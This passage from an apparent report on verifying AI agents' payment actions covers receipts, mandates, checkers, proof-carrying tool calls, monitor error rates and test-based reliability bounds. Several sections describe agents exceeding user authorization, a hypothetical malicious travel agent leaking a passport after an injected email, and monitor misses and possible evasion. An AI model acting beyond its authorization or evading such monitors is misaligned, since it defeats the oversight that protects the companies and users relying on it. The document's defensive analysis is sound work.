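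Receiver-signed receipts can also leave out actions. If the agent uses a service that issues no receipts, the log won't show what the agent did there. A log operator can also return ten valid receipts and withhold ten more. The owner can verify the ten but can't tell from them that others exist. Figuera suggests posting receipts to several independent logs, downloading a whole log, or having the log sign a statement that its answer is complete. The first version of Sello includes none of these safeguards.

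The larger problem is that Figuera reports no adoption, since services have little reason to issue such receipts. For payments, though, the company already has a record from the receiving side in its bank statement. Comparing the agent's log with the statement would catch an omitted or invented payment without a new protocol.

### Following a request through intermediaries

The vendor's service may combine systems from several firms. A gateway might remove personal data from an invoice before it reaches the model, and another program might convert the model's answer to the bank's format. If the company compared only the first request with the final output, it couldn't tell an agreed change from tampering.

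*AEX* records these changes as a chain. The client hashes its request in a standard form, together with an optional random number that helps detect replays. The hash can cover the whole request or only selected fields. In the second case, it can also record that a field was absent, so an intermediary can't add that field undetected.

Each trusted intermediary that rewrites the request signs a receipt containing the request's hash before and after the change. The receipts must form a chain from the client's request to the request the service processed. A similar chain runs from the original output to the version the client receives. The final issuer checks these receipts and signs an attestation that links the two chains.

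Many services send their output in pieces, so AEX also hashes each piece into a running value that starts from the request's hash. If an attacker drops or reorders a piece, the final value no longer matches.

If the formatting program changes the account number on the $48,000 instruction and signs a receipt for the change, the company can establish that the output changed at that step. But the receipt contains only hashes, so the company can show which digits changed only if someone kept both versions. AEX does not establish that an accepted change was correct. The company also has to decide which intermediaries to trust, because a valid signature from a dishonest one would still pass verification.

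### What the draft standards leave out

Several proposals for receipts are now Internet-Drafts, working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. A draft lasts at most six months unless its author renews it, and it has no authority as a standard.

*Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026) specifies a small receipt with twelve required fields, including a hash of the request, the model's name, the policies applied, a timestamp and an outcome, such as allowed or blocked. The verifier needs the issuer's public key from a separate, trusted source, because anyone can put their own key into a receipt and sign it.

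This format has no field for the model's response, and verifiers must reject receipts with extra fields. "Allowed" means the issuer let the request go to the model. For the invoice agent, such a receipt would show that the invoice passed a policy check before reaching the model, but not which payment instruction the model returned.

Chueayen describes other limits. The receipt does not prove that the named model ran or that the decision was right. An issuer can link receipts into a chain but still leave a decision out, and finding the omission takes a record that the issuer did not produce. The issuer also chooses the timestamp, so the signature does not prove when the issuer signed the receipt.

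Other drafts cover some of these gaps. Chueayen describes one that combines hashes of the input and output with TEE attestation, and others for agent actions and access decisions. Figuera describes a draft in which a gateway signs receipts for a public log, but the operator controls the gateway. The IETF's SCITT working group is standardizing signed records and logs for supply chains, though Figuera found no working group draft that applies them to agents' tool calls.

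The missing proof of time would matter in a dispute over the $48,000, where the company may need to show whether someone approved the payment before or after the bank details changed. Sello handles a related problem by relying on the time the log accepted a receipt, because a service with a stolen key can backdate its own timestamp but not the log's.

### What did the user authorize?

A bank receipt can prove that an agent sent a payment, but not that anyone wanted it. Signed payment mandates address this gap. The September 2025 version of Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses three kinds of mandate.

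- A cart mandate records the user's approval of particular items at a particular price, for purchases that the user is present to confirm.
- An intent mandate records conditions that the user signs in advance, such as a price limit, so that the agent can buy later without the user.
- A payment mandate tells the payment network and the card issuer that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

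The cart mandate gives the narrowest evidence of consent, since the user sees the final terms. An intent mandate leaves the agent more discretion, and the parties may later dispute whether a purchase fits its wording. Either mandate can go out of date, like the purchasing agent's spending limit described earlier, so anyone relying on one also needs to know that the user hasn't withdrawn or changed it.

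The protocol is for shopping, but the company could use similar mandates for invoices. Suppose the finance director signs a standing mandate to pay any invoice under $50,000 that matches an approved order, using the account on file. The $48,000 payment satisfies it even if a fraudster changed the account on file last week. If the mandate instead named the supplier's old account number, the payment would fail, and the director would have to sign again before the agent could pay the new account. That adds work each time a supplier changes banks, but it means a person has to approve the change. The director could still sign for the fraudster's account if nobody calls the supplier first.

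### The $48,000 dispute

Suppose the money has gone to a fraudster and the supplier asks why nobody has paid. The standing mandate shows that the director authorized payments of this kind. The AEX chain links the invoice the company submitted to the instruction the vendor returned, and the bank's receipt shows that the bank accepted an instruction with the same hash. If a trusted log recorded the mandate and the receipt, the company can also show which came first. The vendor could not plausibly deny sending the instruction, nor could the director plausibly deny signing the mandate unless someone had stolen the key.

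None of these records shows whether the company owed the $48,000. To find out, someone has to compare the invoice with the order and the delivery records, then check whether those records are accurate.

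## Can a single output be proved correct?

A checker is a program that decides whether one output is correct for one input, without relying on whatever produced the output. It tests the answer itself, whereas a proof that a given model ran would be just as valid if the answer were wrong. For some tasks a checker can fully determine whether an output is correct, but for payments it can determine this only in part, by comparing the invoice with the order and the delivery record.

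### Checking the result instead of the program

The classical way to be sure a program is correct is to prove that it gives the right output on every possible input, which is slow. In *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, Namjoshi and Zuck cite a 1,000-line component of a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run). The component's proof was about 10,000 lines long and took an expert more than a year.

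In 1989 Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed checking a program's results rather than proving the program correct. Their program checker accepts or rejects the result of a single run, and it may use random choices to do so quickly. A user who needs the answer for only one input can then ignore bugs that affect only other inputs.

Checking is often easier if the program supplies more than its answer. For example, a checker can confirm in one pass that a list is in order, but confirming that it contains the same numbers as the original list is about as hard as sorting. If the sorting program also reports where each number came from, one more pass is enough. The same checker then works for every sorting program that reports this. Namjoshi and Zuck describe a similar approach for the kind of compiler component mentioned above. Implementing it took one person three weeks and 200 extra lines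 of code.

A program that supplies such extra data, called a witness, is a certifying algorithm. *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) describes how a bug led the developers of LEDA, a software library, to adopt the idea. In 1991 they added a program that tests whether a network can be drawn with no lines crossing. Two years later a researcher sent them a network that the program had said could not be drawn this way, along with such a drawing. They took days to find the bug. They decided that a bare "no" was not enough, and the program now also identifies the part of the network that makes the drawing impossible. By 2011 there were more than 100 certifying algorithms.

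### Why a witness convinces a skeptic

Suppose a program claims that 53 is the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159. As a witness, it supplies the numbers 1 and −1, which satisfy

1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53

The checker first confirms that 53 divides both numbers (212 = 4 × 53 and 159 = 3 × 53). It then confirms that 212 − 159 = 53. Any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides their difference, so no common divisor can be larger than 53.

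This argument doesn't depend on how the program found 53, so it should convince even someone who thinks the program is broken or malicious. If the program claimed 51, the division would fail. If it claimed 1, which divides both numbers, no witness could work, because adding and subtracting multiples of 212 and 159 always gives a multiple of 53. The checker's soundness error is therefore zero.

The checker can have bugs too. Alkassar and colleagues discuss a checker for a program that pairs up as many clients of a dating service as possible. An earlier published version of this checker didn't test whether anyone appeared in two pairs. They rewrote it and used proof software to show that the code performs the right tests and that passing them guarantees a correct answer. This was feasible because the checker is much simpler than the program it checks.

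### Models that prove their answers

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to machine learning. In its example, a student asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. The model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks, but the student can't tell from that score whether this answer is correct. Asking for an explanation may not help, because the model can argue persuasively for a wrong answer. A proof that a reliable checker accepts would show that the answer is correct.

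In their framework, people write the checker by hand. The checker may ask the model several rounds of questions before it accepts or rejects the answer. The framework defines three properties.

- *Completeness*: for every input, some prover can always get the checker to accept the correct answer.
- *Soundness*: for every input and every wrong answer, the checker accepts with probability at most s. This holds against any prover, even one that knows the checker's code and has unlimited computing power.
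- *Verifiability*: on inputs drawn from a stated distribution, the checker accepts the model's answer with probability at least β.

Soundness helps the student because it applies to his particular question, whereas verifiability is an aggregate guarantee about how often he can expect to get a proof from the model.

The two together also bound the model's accuracy. Each accepted answer is either correct or wrong, so

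β ≤ P(accepted and correct) + P(accepted and wrong)

The first term on the right is at most P(correct), and soundness limits the second to s. Therefore

P(correct) ≥ β − s

If the checker accepts 96% of a model's answers and has a soundness error of 1%, the model is right at least 95% of the time. Testers can estimate the acceptance rate, β, without an answer key by running the checker on a sample of questions.

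The soundness error is the maximum probability that a checker accepts a wrong answer, which is different from the probability that an accepted answer is wrong. If a model answers 10,000 questions and gets only 100 right, with a valid proof for each of those 100, a checker with a soundness error of 1% could accept all 100 and, on average, as many as 99 of the 9,900 wrong answers. About half of the accepted answers would then be wrong. The soundness error can easily be reduced by requiring an answer to pass several checks, each with fresh random choices. Six checks lower it from 1% to one in a trillion.

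Amit and colleagues tested the idea on greatest common divisors. They trained small, 6.3-million-parameter language models on pairs of numbers up to 10,000. The models had to produce both the answer and a witness like the one above, and were then tested on 1,000 new pairs.

| Training data | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | Not applicable |
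| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Answers and proofs, then rewards for proofs the checker accepted | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers and proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

This checker's soundness error is zero, so every answer with a valid proof was correct. But a missing proof was often weak evidence of a mistake. The model trained on plain answers and proofs failed to prove 39.7% of its answers, though only 1.2% of its answers were wrong, so about 97% of its unproved answers were correct. For the model trained with intermediate steps, about 65% of unproved answers were correct.

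Training with rewards took over a month, while each training run with intermediate steps took about 75 minutes. Training against a checker has since become common for large language models, but in this framework each task still needs its own checker and trained model.

Current models can write much harder proofs than earlier ones could. *A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) describes using a coding agent based on Claude Opus 5.5 to write some of the project's proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Models available earlier in the project had invented results and left proofs unfinished. Lean checks an AI's proofs by the same rules as a person's, but the researchers still had to check that the theorems expressed the properties they wanted.

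### When nobody can write the checker

For many tasks there is no exact definition of a correct answer, so developers might train a verifier on labelled examples instead. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, calculate how many examples this takes. Suppose that one of N candidate verifiers is perfect, but nobody knows which one. To find a candidate with an error rate of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

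(1/ε) × (ln N + ln(1/δ))

labelled solutions. With a million candidates, an error rate of 1% and a 5% chance of failure, that comes to about 1,700.

However, the 1% is an average over solutions like those in the training data. If a model learns that the verifier rejected one of its steps, it can try other steps until the verifier accepts. Balcan and colleagues point out that nothing then guarantees the final solution is correct, since the model has had many attempts and may have moved far from the training data. They also define a stronger verifier that, on most problems, accepts no faulty solution. Training it requires known correct solutions, and its guarantee still applies to a population of problems, so the student could not be sure that it held for his question.

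### Proofs that come before an action

When an agent makes payments, it would be best to have the proof before the money is sent. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes a four-step method for this and mentions invoice approval as a possible use.

1. The company writes its policy as a logical formula.
2. A compiler combines the formula with the details of the proposed action and turns them into an equation.
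3. The agent, or a program that assists it, produces a cryptographic proof that the equation has a solution.
4. The receiving system checks the proof and refuses the action if the proof fails.

The translation into an equation gives every formula a value, which is zero if the formula is true and positive if it is false. "a equals b" becomes (a − b)², "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. Suppose the policy requires that the amount match the order and that the money go to one of the supplier's two approved accounts, A₁ and A₂. The equation is then

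(amount − order)² + (account − A₁)² × (account − A₂)² = 0

Neither term can be negative, so a wrong amount can't cancel out a wrong account. If the agent tries to pay $48,000 against an order for $47,900, the left side is at least 10,000, and no proof will pass verification except with the tiny probability of the cryptography's soundness error.

The proof can also hide private data. For example, a bank could confirm that an account is on the company's approved list without seeing the list. But if the company has all the records and does the checking itself, an ordinary program can make the same comparison without cryptography. Gabbay offers a proposal rather than a working system, and leaves measuring the computing resources needed for proving to future work.

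Some policies depend on what happens after the action starts. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) require an agent to attach a Lean proof to each use of a tool. The proof must show that the agreed limits will hold in every situation that a formal model of the tool allows, including those the agent can't rule out from what it sees. A program called the Airlock works out the statement to prove, checks the proof, and only then performs the action.

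Suppose the invoice agent has a monthly budget of $2,000,000 and has already committed $1,951,900. A $48,000 payment would bring the total to $1,999,900. But if the bank can charge a fee of up to $150, the total could reach $2,000,050, so the agent can't prove that the payment stays within the budget. The Airlock would block it even if the actual fee turned out to be $20.

Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate their system with a travel agent that has bad motives. It tries to book a hotel that pays the agent's owner a commission, and later tries to send the client's passport in response to a malicious email. The Airlock rejects the booking because the hotel has no qualifying rating, and the email because the recipient isn't approved, so it doesn't need to detect the conflict of interest or the attack. The guarantee covers any agent, including a malicious one, but the parties still have to trust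 the proof checker, the Airlock's software, and the formal descriptions of the tools.

They also have to trust the hotel ratings. No formula can define a good hotel, so the parties agree in advance on an AI model and a prompt, and the contract treats the resulting rating as true. The proof then shows that the hotel's recorded rating is at least 7 out of 10, but the family still has to rely on the model's rating to predict whether they will like the hotel.

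### What an incomplete result can prove

Even with a perfect checker, an agent may not have enough information to prove a claim. In the earlier database example, the agent counting accounts received 100 rows and an exact total of 343. Zhang treats a claim about the result as certain only if it is true in every complete result that fits what the database reported.

Every possible result here has 343 rows, so the total is certain. Suppose that 12 of the 100 visible rows meet a further condition. The 243 missing rows might all meet it, or none might, so the full count is between 12 and 255. The agent therefore has evidence for "at least 12" but not for exactly 12. Similarly, the largest value on the page is only a lower bound on the largest value overall. If the database hadn't reported a total, the agent could be certain only that there were at least 100 accounts.

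The same problem could lead the invoice agent to pay a bill twice. Suppose it looks for an earlier payment of the $48,000 invoice and sees only the first 100 of 343 past payments to this supplier. A match among these proves that the database records an earlier payment. If none matches, the agent still has to retrieve the other 243 before it can rule out a duplicate.

An output known to be correct can also become uncertain when the data behind it changes. In Zhang's example, someone corrects the database on March 10, after the agent has saved its answer. The saved answer may no longer be right, so the system has to flag it before anyone uses it in a fraud report.

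### The specification problem

A proof of correctness needs true inputs and a formal specification, which is an exact statement of what counts as correct. For the $48,000 payment, a checker has both for some questions but not for others.

| Question | Can a checker answer it? |
|---|---|
| Does the amount match the approved order? | Yes, from the invoice and the order |
| Is the payee on the approved list? | Yes, from the list |
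| Do the company's records show an earlier payment of this invoice? | Yes, from the complete payment history |
| Does the account on file belong to the supplier? | No, because the record itself may be false |
| Is the invoice genuine? | No, because a forged invoice can match an order in every detail |
| Does the company want to make this payment? | No, because a formula captures only what someone thought to write down |

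Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, calls the first kind of question computational verification and the second semantic verification, and attempts only the first. One experiment in the paper shows how much an incomplete specification can matter. Koomullil injected unsafe actions into an agent that worked with files in a test environment. A list of forbidden patterns blocked 28% of them. A system that required Lean-checked certificates blocked 67%, short of the 95% target, and blocked no acceptable actions.

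The misses occurred because the specification lacked clauses ruling those actions out, not because the proof checker failed. Koomullil notes that one can identify the clauses to add from the log of missed attacks, which is an advantage over a system that fails without explanation. The drawback is that a company could discover a missing clause only after a fraud has succeeded.

Formal models also depend on the records they receive. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) presents a Lean-checked model of when an agent has permission to act. It lists the agent's intent and whether the approval service keeps its records correctly among the things Lean does not prove. An approval that nobody gave could therefore pass every check if it appeared in those records.

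A user's intent is harder to specify than an amount or an account. In the database example, "during March" could refer to when the accounts were in contact or when someone recorded the contact. Either query would run, and the agent could prove that its answer followed from the query it chose. Zhang concludes that nothing inside the data system can establish which meaning the user intended, so the system should mark the interpretation as uncertified unless a person confirms it. An instruction to "pay everything due this week" raises the same difficulty if an invoice is in dispute.

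The company can write a clause only for a danger it knows about, such as a recent change of bank details. To catch a fraud that nobody there has thought of, it would need a person or a monitor to notice that something about the payment looks wrong.

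## How much does a monitor's verdict on one action tell us?

A monitor is a classifier, model or rule that examines an output or action and passes or flags it. Unlike a checker, it doesn't need an exact definition of a correct payment, but it sometimes passes bad payments and flags good ones. The strength of its verdict as evidence about one payment depends on how often it errs over many payments and on what share of payments are bad.

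### Signal, threshold, verdict

A monitor starts from a signal, usually a score computed for each action. For a payment, the score might be a model's estimate of the probability that the payment is acceptable. The monitor flags the payment if the score falls below a threshold. The company decides in advance what happens next. It might release every payment that passes, block those with very low scores, and send the other flagged ones to an employee or to a slower, more expensive monitor.

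Two rates describe the monitor's accuracy. The detection rate is the share of unacceptable actions that it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of acceptable actions that it flags. Moving the threshold so that the monitor flags more actions raises both rates, so a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate. A monitor that flagged every payment would have a detection rate of 100%.

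### Ten wrong payments in 10,000

Suppose 10 of the month's 10,000 payments are wrong, and the monitor flags 90% of wrong payments and 2% of correct ones.

| | Wrong payments | Right payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | about 200 | about 209 |
| Passed | 1 | about 9,790 | about 9,791 |

Only 9 of the 209 flagged payments, or 4.3%, are bad. Of the payments that pass, 1 in 9,791 is bad, compared with 1 in 1,000 of all payments.

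The share of flags that are right is the monitor's precision. If b is the base rate (the share of all payments that are wrong), d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then

precision = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

The next table changes only the base rate.

| Wrong payments in 10,000 | Flags | Share of flags that are right | Wrong payments among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 201 | 0.4% | 1 in 98,000 |
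| 10 | 209 | 4.3% | 1 in 9,791 |
| 100 | 288 | 31% | 1 in 971 |
| 1,000 | 1,080 | 83% | 1 in 89 |

A flag multiplies the odds that a payment is wrong by d/f, which is 45 here. A pass multiplies them by (1 − d)/(1 − f), or about 0.1. These two factors are all the evidence in a verdict, and someone had to estimate both from many payments, so the weight of this per-interaction evidence depends on aggregate evidence.

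The odds that a payment is wrong, before the monitor gives its verdict, can also differ greatly between payments in the same month. Suppose that 8 of the 10 wrong payments are among the 40 that follow a change of bank details. If the monitor's error rates are the same for both groups, a flag on one of those 40 is right 92% of the time, while a flag on any other payment is right 0.9% of the time. If the monitor passes the $48,000 payment, that payment still has a 1 in 40 chance of being wrong, much higher than the 1 in 1,000 chance for an average unmonitored payment.

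Stefan Axelsson described the base-rate problem for computer intrusion detection in 2000, and security teams still face it. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements from a security center that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% were true attacks. Another 49% were alerts where the rule had correctly matched an activity, but the activity had a business justification.

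Tests of monitors for AI agents often contain so many attacks that they hide how many alerts would be false in ordinary use. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases. One detector they built ranked a hijacked session above a harmless one 88% of the time, but if 2% of sessions were hijacked, it would raise about 12 false alerts for every true one. It flagged 12% of ordinary sessions and 39% of harmless sessions chosen to be hard to tell from attacks, so its precision depends on how common each kind of harmless session is.

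Some newer tests do state a base rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict unethical actions before they happen, assumes 8%. It counts a monitor as informative if it misses at most 25% of the bad cases and at least 70% of its flags are correct. If a monitor just met both conditions at that base rate, only 2.6% of its flags would be correct at a base rate of 1 in 1,000.

### Rules, trained classifiers and judges

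The signal can come from written rules, from a classifier trained on examples, or from a language model asked to judge the action.

Rules that match text patterns are predictable and take little compute, but they can easily flag innocent text. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) compared 847 such patterns with a judge, GPT-4.1-mini, on 216 runs of coding agents, half of which contained a harmful action. The patterns flagged 86% of the harmful runs and 78% of the clean ones. In the harmful runs they flagged, the first alert came on average five steps before the agent did anything wrong. The judge flagged 95% of the harmful runs and 5.6% of the clean ones. If 8.1% of runs were harmful, 60% of the judge's flags and 9% of the patterns' flags would be correct. If 1 in 1,000 runs were harmful, only 1.7% of the judge's flags would be correct.

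A rule can do much better if it targets the actual danger. In the example above, a rule that held every payment made after a change of bank details would flag 40 payments and catch 8 of the 10 wrong ones. The monitor catches 9 but raises about 170 more false alarms.

A trained classifier can find patterns that nobody wrote down, but those patterns may be specific to the benchmark. Abbasi and colleagues trained a classifier on the full text of agent sessions from one benchmark, and it separated hijacked from harmless sessions in that benchmark almost perfectly. It did barely better than chance on a second benchmark because it had learned the wording of the synthetic sessions it was trained on.

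A language-model judge needs no such training. Abbasi and colleagues tested one that uses a published prompt to check whether an agent's latest action pursues a goal the user didn't set. It ranked a hijacked session above a harmless one 93% of the time on the second benchmark. Its false alarm rate was much less stable. Running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 4% of the harmless sessions on that benchmark and 31% on the other. A company that installs a judge therefore needs to measure the false alarm rate on its own payments.

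Judges also take computing power, since each check is another call to a model. OpenAI added monitoring for misaligned behavior to all external use of its GPT-6 Astra model that involves tools, and reports that the monitoring takes significant computing power.

Someone who studies a monitor may be able to evade it, so a detection rate measured on ordinary mistakes may not hold for fraud.

### Choosing the threshold

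Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, set the threshold in a way that guarantees one of the two error rates. They use a calibration set, which is a sample of outputs already labelled safe or unsafe. Their monitor scores a response repeatedly while the model is writing it, and raises an alarm the first time the score falls below the threshold λ. They define two risks:

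false alarm risk = P(some score falls below λ, given that the output is safe)

missed detection risk = P(no score falls below λ, given that the output is unsafe)

To keep the false alarm risk at or below a target ε, they choose the largest λ for which

n/(n+1) × R + 1/(n+1) ≤ ε

where n is the number of safe outputs in the calibration set and R is the share of them that the monitor would flag. The largest λ is best because it catches the most unsafe outputs within the limit. The term 1/(n+1) allows for the worst case, in which the next safe output is a false alarm. With 999 acceptable payments and a target of 2%, the threshold can flag at most 19 of them, because (19 + 1)/1,000 = 2%.

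This method controls the risk *in expectation*. If the company drew many calibration sets and chose a threshold from each, the false alarm risk would average at most 2%. But the company draws only one set, and in this example the risk would exceed 2% for nearly half of the sets it might draw.

Control *with high probability* is stricter because it replaces the left side of the formula with an upper confidence bound on the risk. The risk then exceeds ε for at most a share δ of possible calibration sets. With δ at 5% and an exact binomial bound, the threshold could flag only 12 of the 999 payments rather than 19. The monitor would then raise fewer false alarms but miss more wrong payments. Schirmer and colleagues suggest this version when a single violation would be serious and there are enough calibration cases. Both versions assume that new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases.

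The same approach can limit missed detections instead. The calculation then uses only the unsafe outputs in the calibration set and takes the smallest λ that meets the target. The invoice agent produces few unsafe outputs. To guarantee in expectation that the monitor misses at most 10% of wrong payments, the company needs at least 9 known wrong payments, and with only 9, the threshold has to flag every one. A 1% limit requires at least 99, or about ten months of errors at 10 a month.

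Schirmer and colleagues tested the method in two settings. In the first, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B solved competition math problems, with success rates of 90% and 26%, and a separate model scored each step of the solution. In the second, the monitor looked for harmful content in two collections of conversations. The false alarm rate stayed within its target in both settings. The single threshold caught fewer of the wrong math solutions than monitors based on sequential tests, but it caught them earlier, about halfway through the solution on average.

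The share of unsafe outputs the monitor caught depended mostly on its signal. In one collection of conversations, the signal came from a model trained to find harmful text token by token, and the monitor caught nearly all harmful responses. In the other, it came from Llama Guard, an earlier version of the filter in Jin and colleagues' tests, and the detection rate never reached 80%. On Mistral's math solutions, Schirmer and colleagues also tried using Mistral's confidence in its own tokens, a signal that needs no separate scoring model. With a false alarm target of around 30%, the monitor caught about half of the wrong solutions using this signal, compared with over 90% using the separate scoring model. They conclude that the quality of the signal limits how well a monitor can perform.

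A monitor can have a guaranteed false alarm rate and still detect nothing. *PrefixGuard* (2026) reports 48 runs of a monitor with thresholds set for a 10% false alarm rate, and in 25 of them the monitor never raised an alert. Successful agents had reached the highest risk level so often during calibration that no permitted threshold could flag that level.

The guarantee also doesn't change the base rate. Even if the monitor in the payment example had a guaranteed false alarm rate of 2%, only 4.3% of its flags would be right.

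### A cheap monitor and a plain check

Having a language model judge every step can cost more than running the agent. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, built a monitor that takes less than a millisecond per step, including the time to prepare the data. It uses the text of each step, the agent's uncertainty about its tokens, and a record of the agent's tool calls. It learns only from successful runs to predict what the next step will look like. As the agent works, the monitor adds up its prediction errors and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold.

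Across nine collections of real agent runs, the monitor caught between 48% and 100% of the cases where an agent got stuck in a loop. It caught at most 20% of the cases where a tool returned the wrong document. It also had to be calibrated separately for each agent. When Dubey calibrated it on one model and used it on another, it flagged 75% of the healthy runs.

Dubey planned to pass some cases to a language-model judge, and at first assumed that it had a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 2%, as in the payment example. When Dubey measured a real judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rates were 54.8% and 5.2%. Replacing the assumed rates with the measured ones lowered the combined system's detection from 82% to 43% of what judging every step would achieve. In the payment example, the measured rates would produce about 525 flags, 1% of them correct, and miss four or five of the ten wrong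 payments.

The monitor needed a new calibration for every deployment and still raised false alarms, so Dubey added a deterministic check beside it. The check uses the results the agent's tools returned to recompute the total the agent reported. A second check confirms that the agent made every tool call the task required, and neither check has a threshold to set.

| | Failures caught | False alarms |
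|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 |
| Recomputed total | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Recomputed total and required calls | 96% | 0 of 63 |

Dubey had written the checks after studying failures in these same runs, so the comparison favored them. On 120 later runs, with the checks unchanged, the two together caught 93% of failures and raised no false alarms in 64 healthy runs. At 95% confidence, the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as 4.6%, which would mean up to 460 false alarms in a month of 10,000 payments.

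A failed check also shows what went wrong. When Dubey returned an agent to an earlier step and told it which check had failed, the agent recovered from 45% of its failures, compared with 16% when it simply tried again.

Both methods miss values that are wrong but look normal, and Dubey says detecting them takes an outside reference. A fraudster's account number in the supplier record is one such value, because the agent would behave normally while copying it.

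### Monitors in daily use

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a monitor for the outputs of Anthropic's Claude models. According to Anthropic, a lightweight probe of the model's internal activations screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. This adds about 1% to the computation required. The system refuses 0.05% of production traffic, or one exchange in 2,000. Some of those refusals are presumably justified, so the false alarm rate is unlikely to be higher than 0.05%.

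For actions, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports how often a monitor wrongly blocks an action and how often it wrongly allows one. Claude Code is a coding agent that used to ask its user to approve most commands. In auto mode, fixed rules let through harmless actions such as reading a file, and a language model judges the rest. The model first makes a quick decision to allow or block the action. If it decides to block, it evaluates the action again with step-by-step reasoning.

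| | False alarms on 10,000 real actions | Misses on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user authorized | Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more of the dangerous actions through. The 17% is the most relevant miss rate, but it comes from only 52 cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, about one block in six would be correct. A wrong block usually does little harm here, because the agent receives the reason and can try another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to step in.

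In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A monitor for payments could make a similar mistake with the finance director's standing mandate.

Auto mode became the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that auto mode missed 7% of synthetic attacks, but says this is not its miss rate on real traffic. It also describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary approval requests. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers blocked about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

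If a company sends flagged payments to an employee for review, and 200 of the 209 flags each month are false, the employee could easily fall into the habit of approving everything. But the experiment measured people working through routine prompts, and Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

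## What do test results say about the next action?

Neither a monitor nor a tired reviewer stops every wrong payment, so it matters how many the agent makes. The company can estimate this by running the agent on test invoices before it handles real money. Even a perfect score leaves some doubt, because an agent that rarely fails can get through a long test without failing.

### A test without failures

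If the agent gets each payment wrong with probability p, independently of the others, it gets n test payments in a row right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded from 2.996. After 3,000 clean tests, the company can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.1%. An agent with that failure rate would still make 10 wrong payments a month on average. Hoeffding's formula, which gave the margin for the auditors' sample, would give a looser bound of 2.5% here, because it allows for as much random variation as a failure rate near 50% would produce.

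| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Time to process as many real payments |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 1 day |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 9 days |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 3 months |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 25 years |

One in a million is a reasonable target, because at that rate the agent would have about a 1% chance of making at least one wrong payment in a month.

When a test does find failures, the exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval replaces the zero-failure bound. Its lower end is the failure rate at which a result this bad or worse would have a 2.5% probability, and its upper end is the rate at which a result this good or better would have the same probability. For 10 failures in 10,000 tests, the interval runs from 0.048% to 0.18%, so the agent could be making anywhere from 5 to 18 wrong payments a month. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell,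 Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses this interval to show the uncertainty in its own estimates of rare failures. For the auditors who found 10 wrong payments among 1,000, the interval's upper limit is 1.8%, compared with Hoeffding's 5.3%.

Many evaluations report the observed failure rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. When a test run has no failures, the estimated standard error is zero, so this interval implies that the failure rate is exactly zero. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, warn against that conclusion. The interval is an approximation based on the central limit theorem (CLT), and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against it for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

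### Repeated and related tests

The bound depends on the number of independent tests. A company with only 30 test invoices could run each one 100 times and report 3,000 clean tests. But if the agent always treats a given invoice the same way, the repeats add no information, and the bound is 9.5%, not 0.1%.

Real agents vary between attempts, so repeats do add something. Milletarì and Kundu work out how much. For M tasks with N attempts at each, the variance of the average success rate is

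τ²/M + q/(N × M)

where τ² measures how much the success probability differs between tasks, and q is the average variance of a single attempt at a fixed task. More attempts shrink only the second term. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, the standard error was 0.073. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks gave 0.025, which made the result look about three times as precise as it was.

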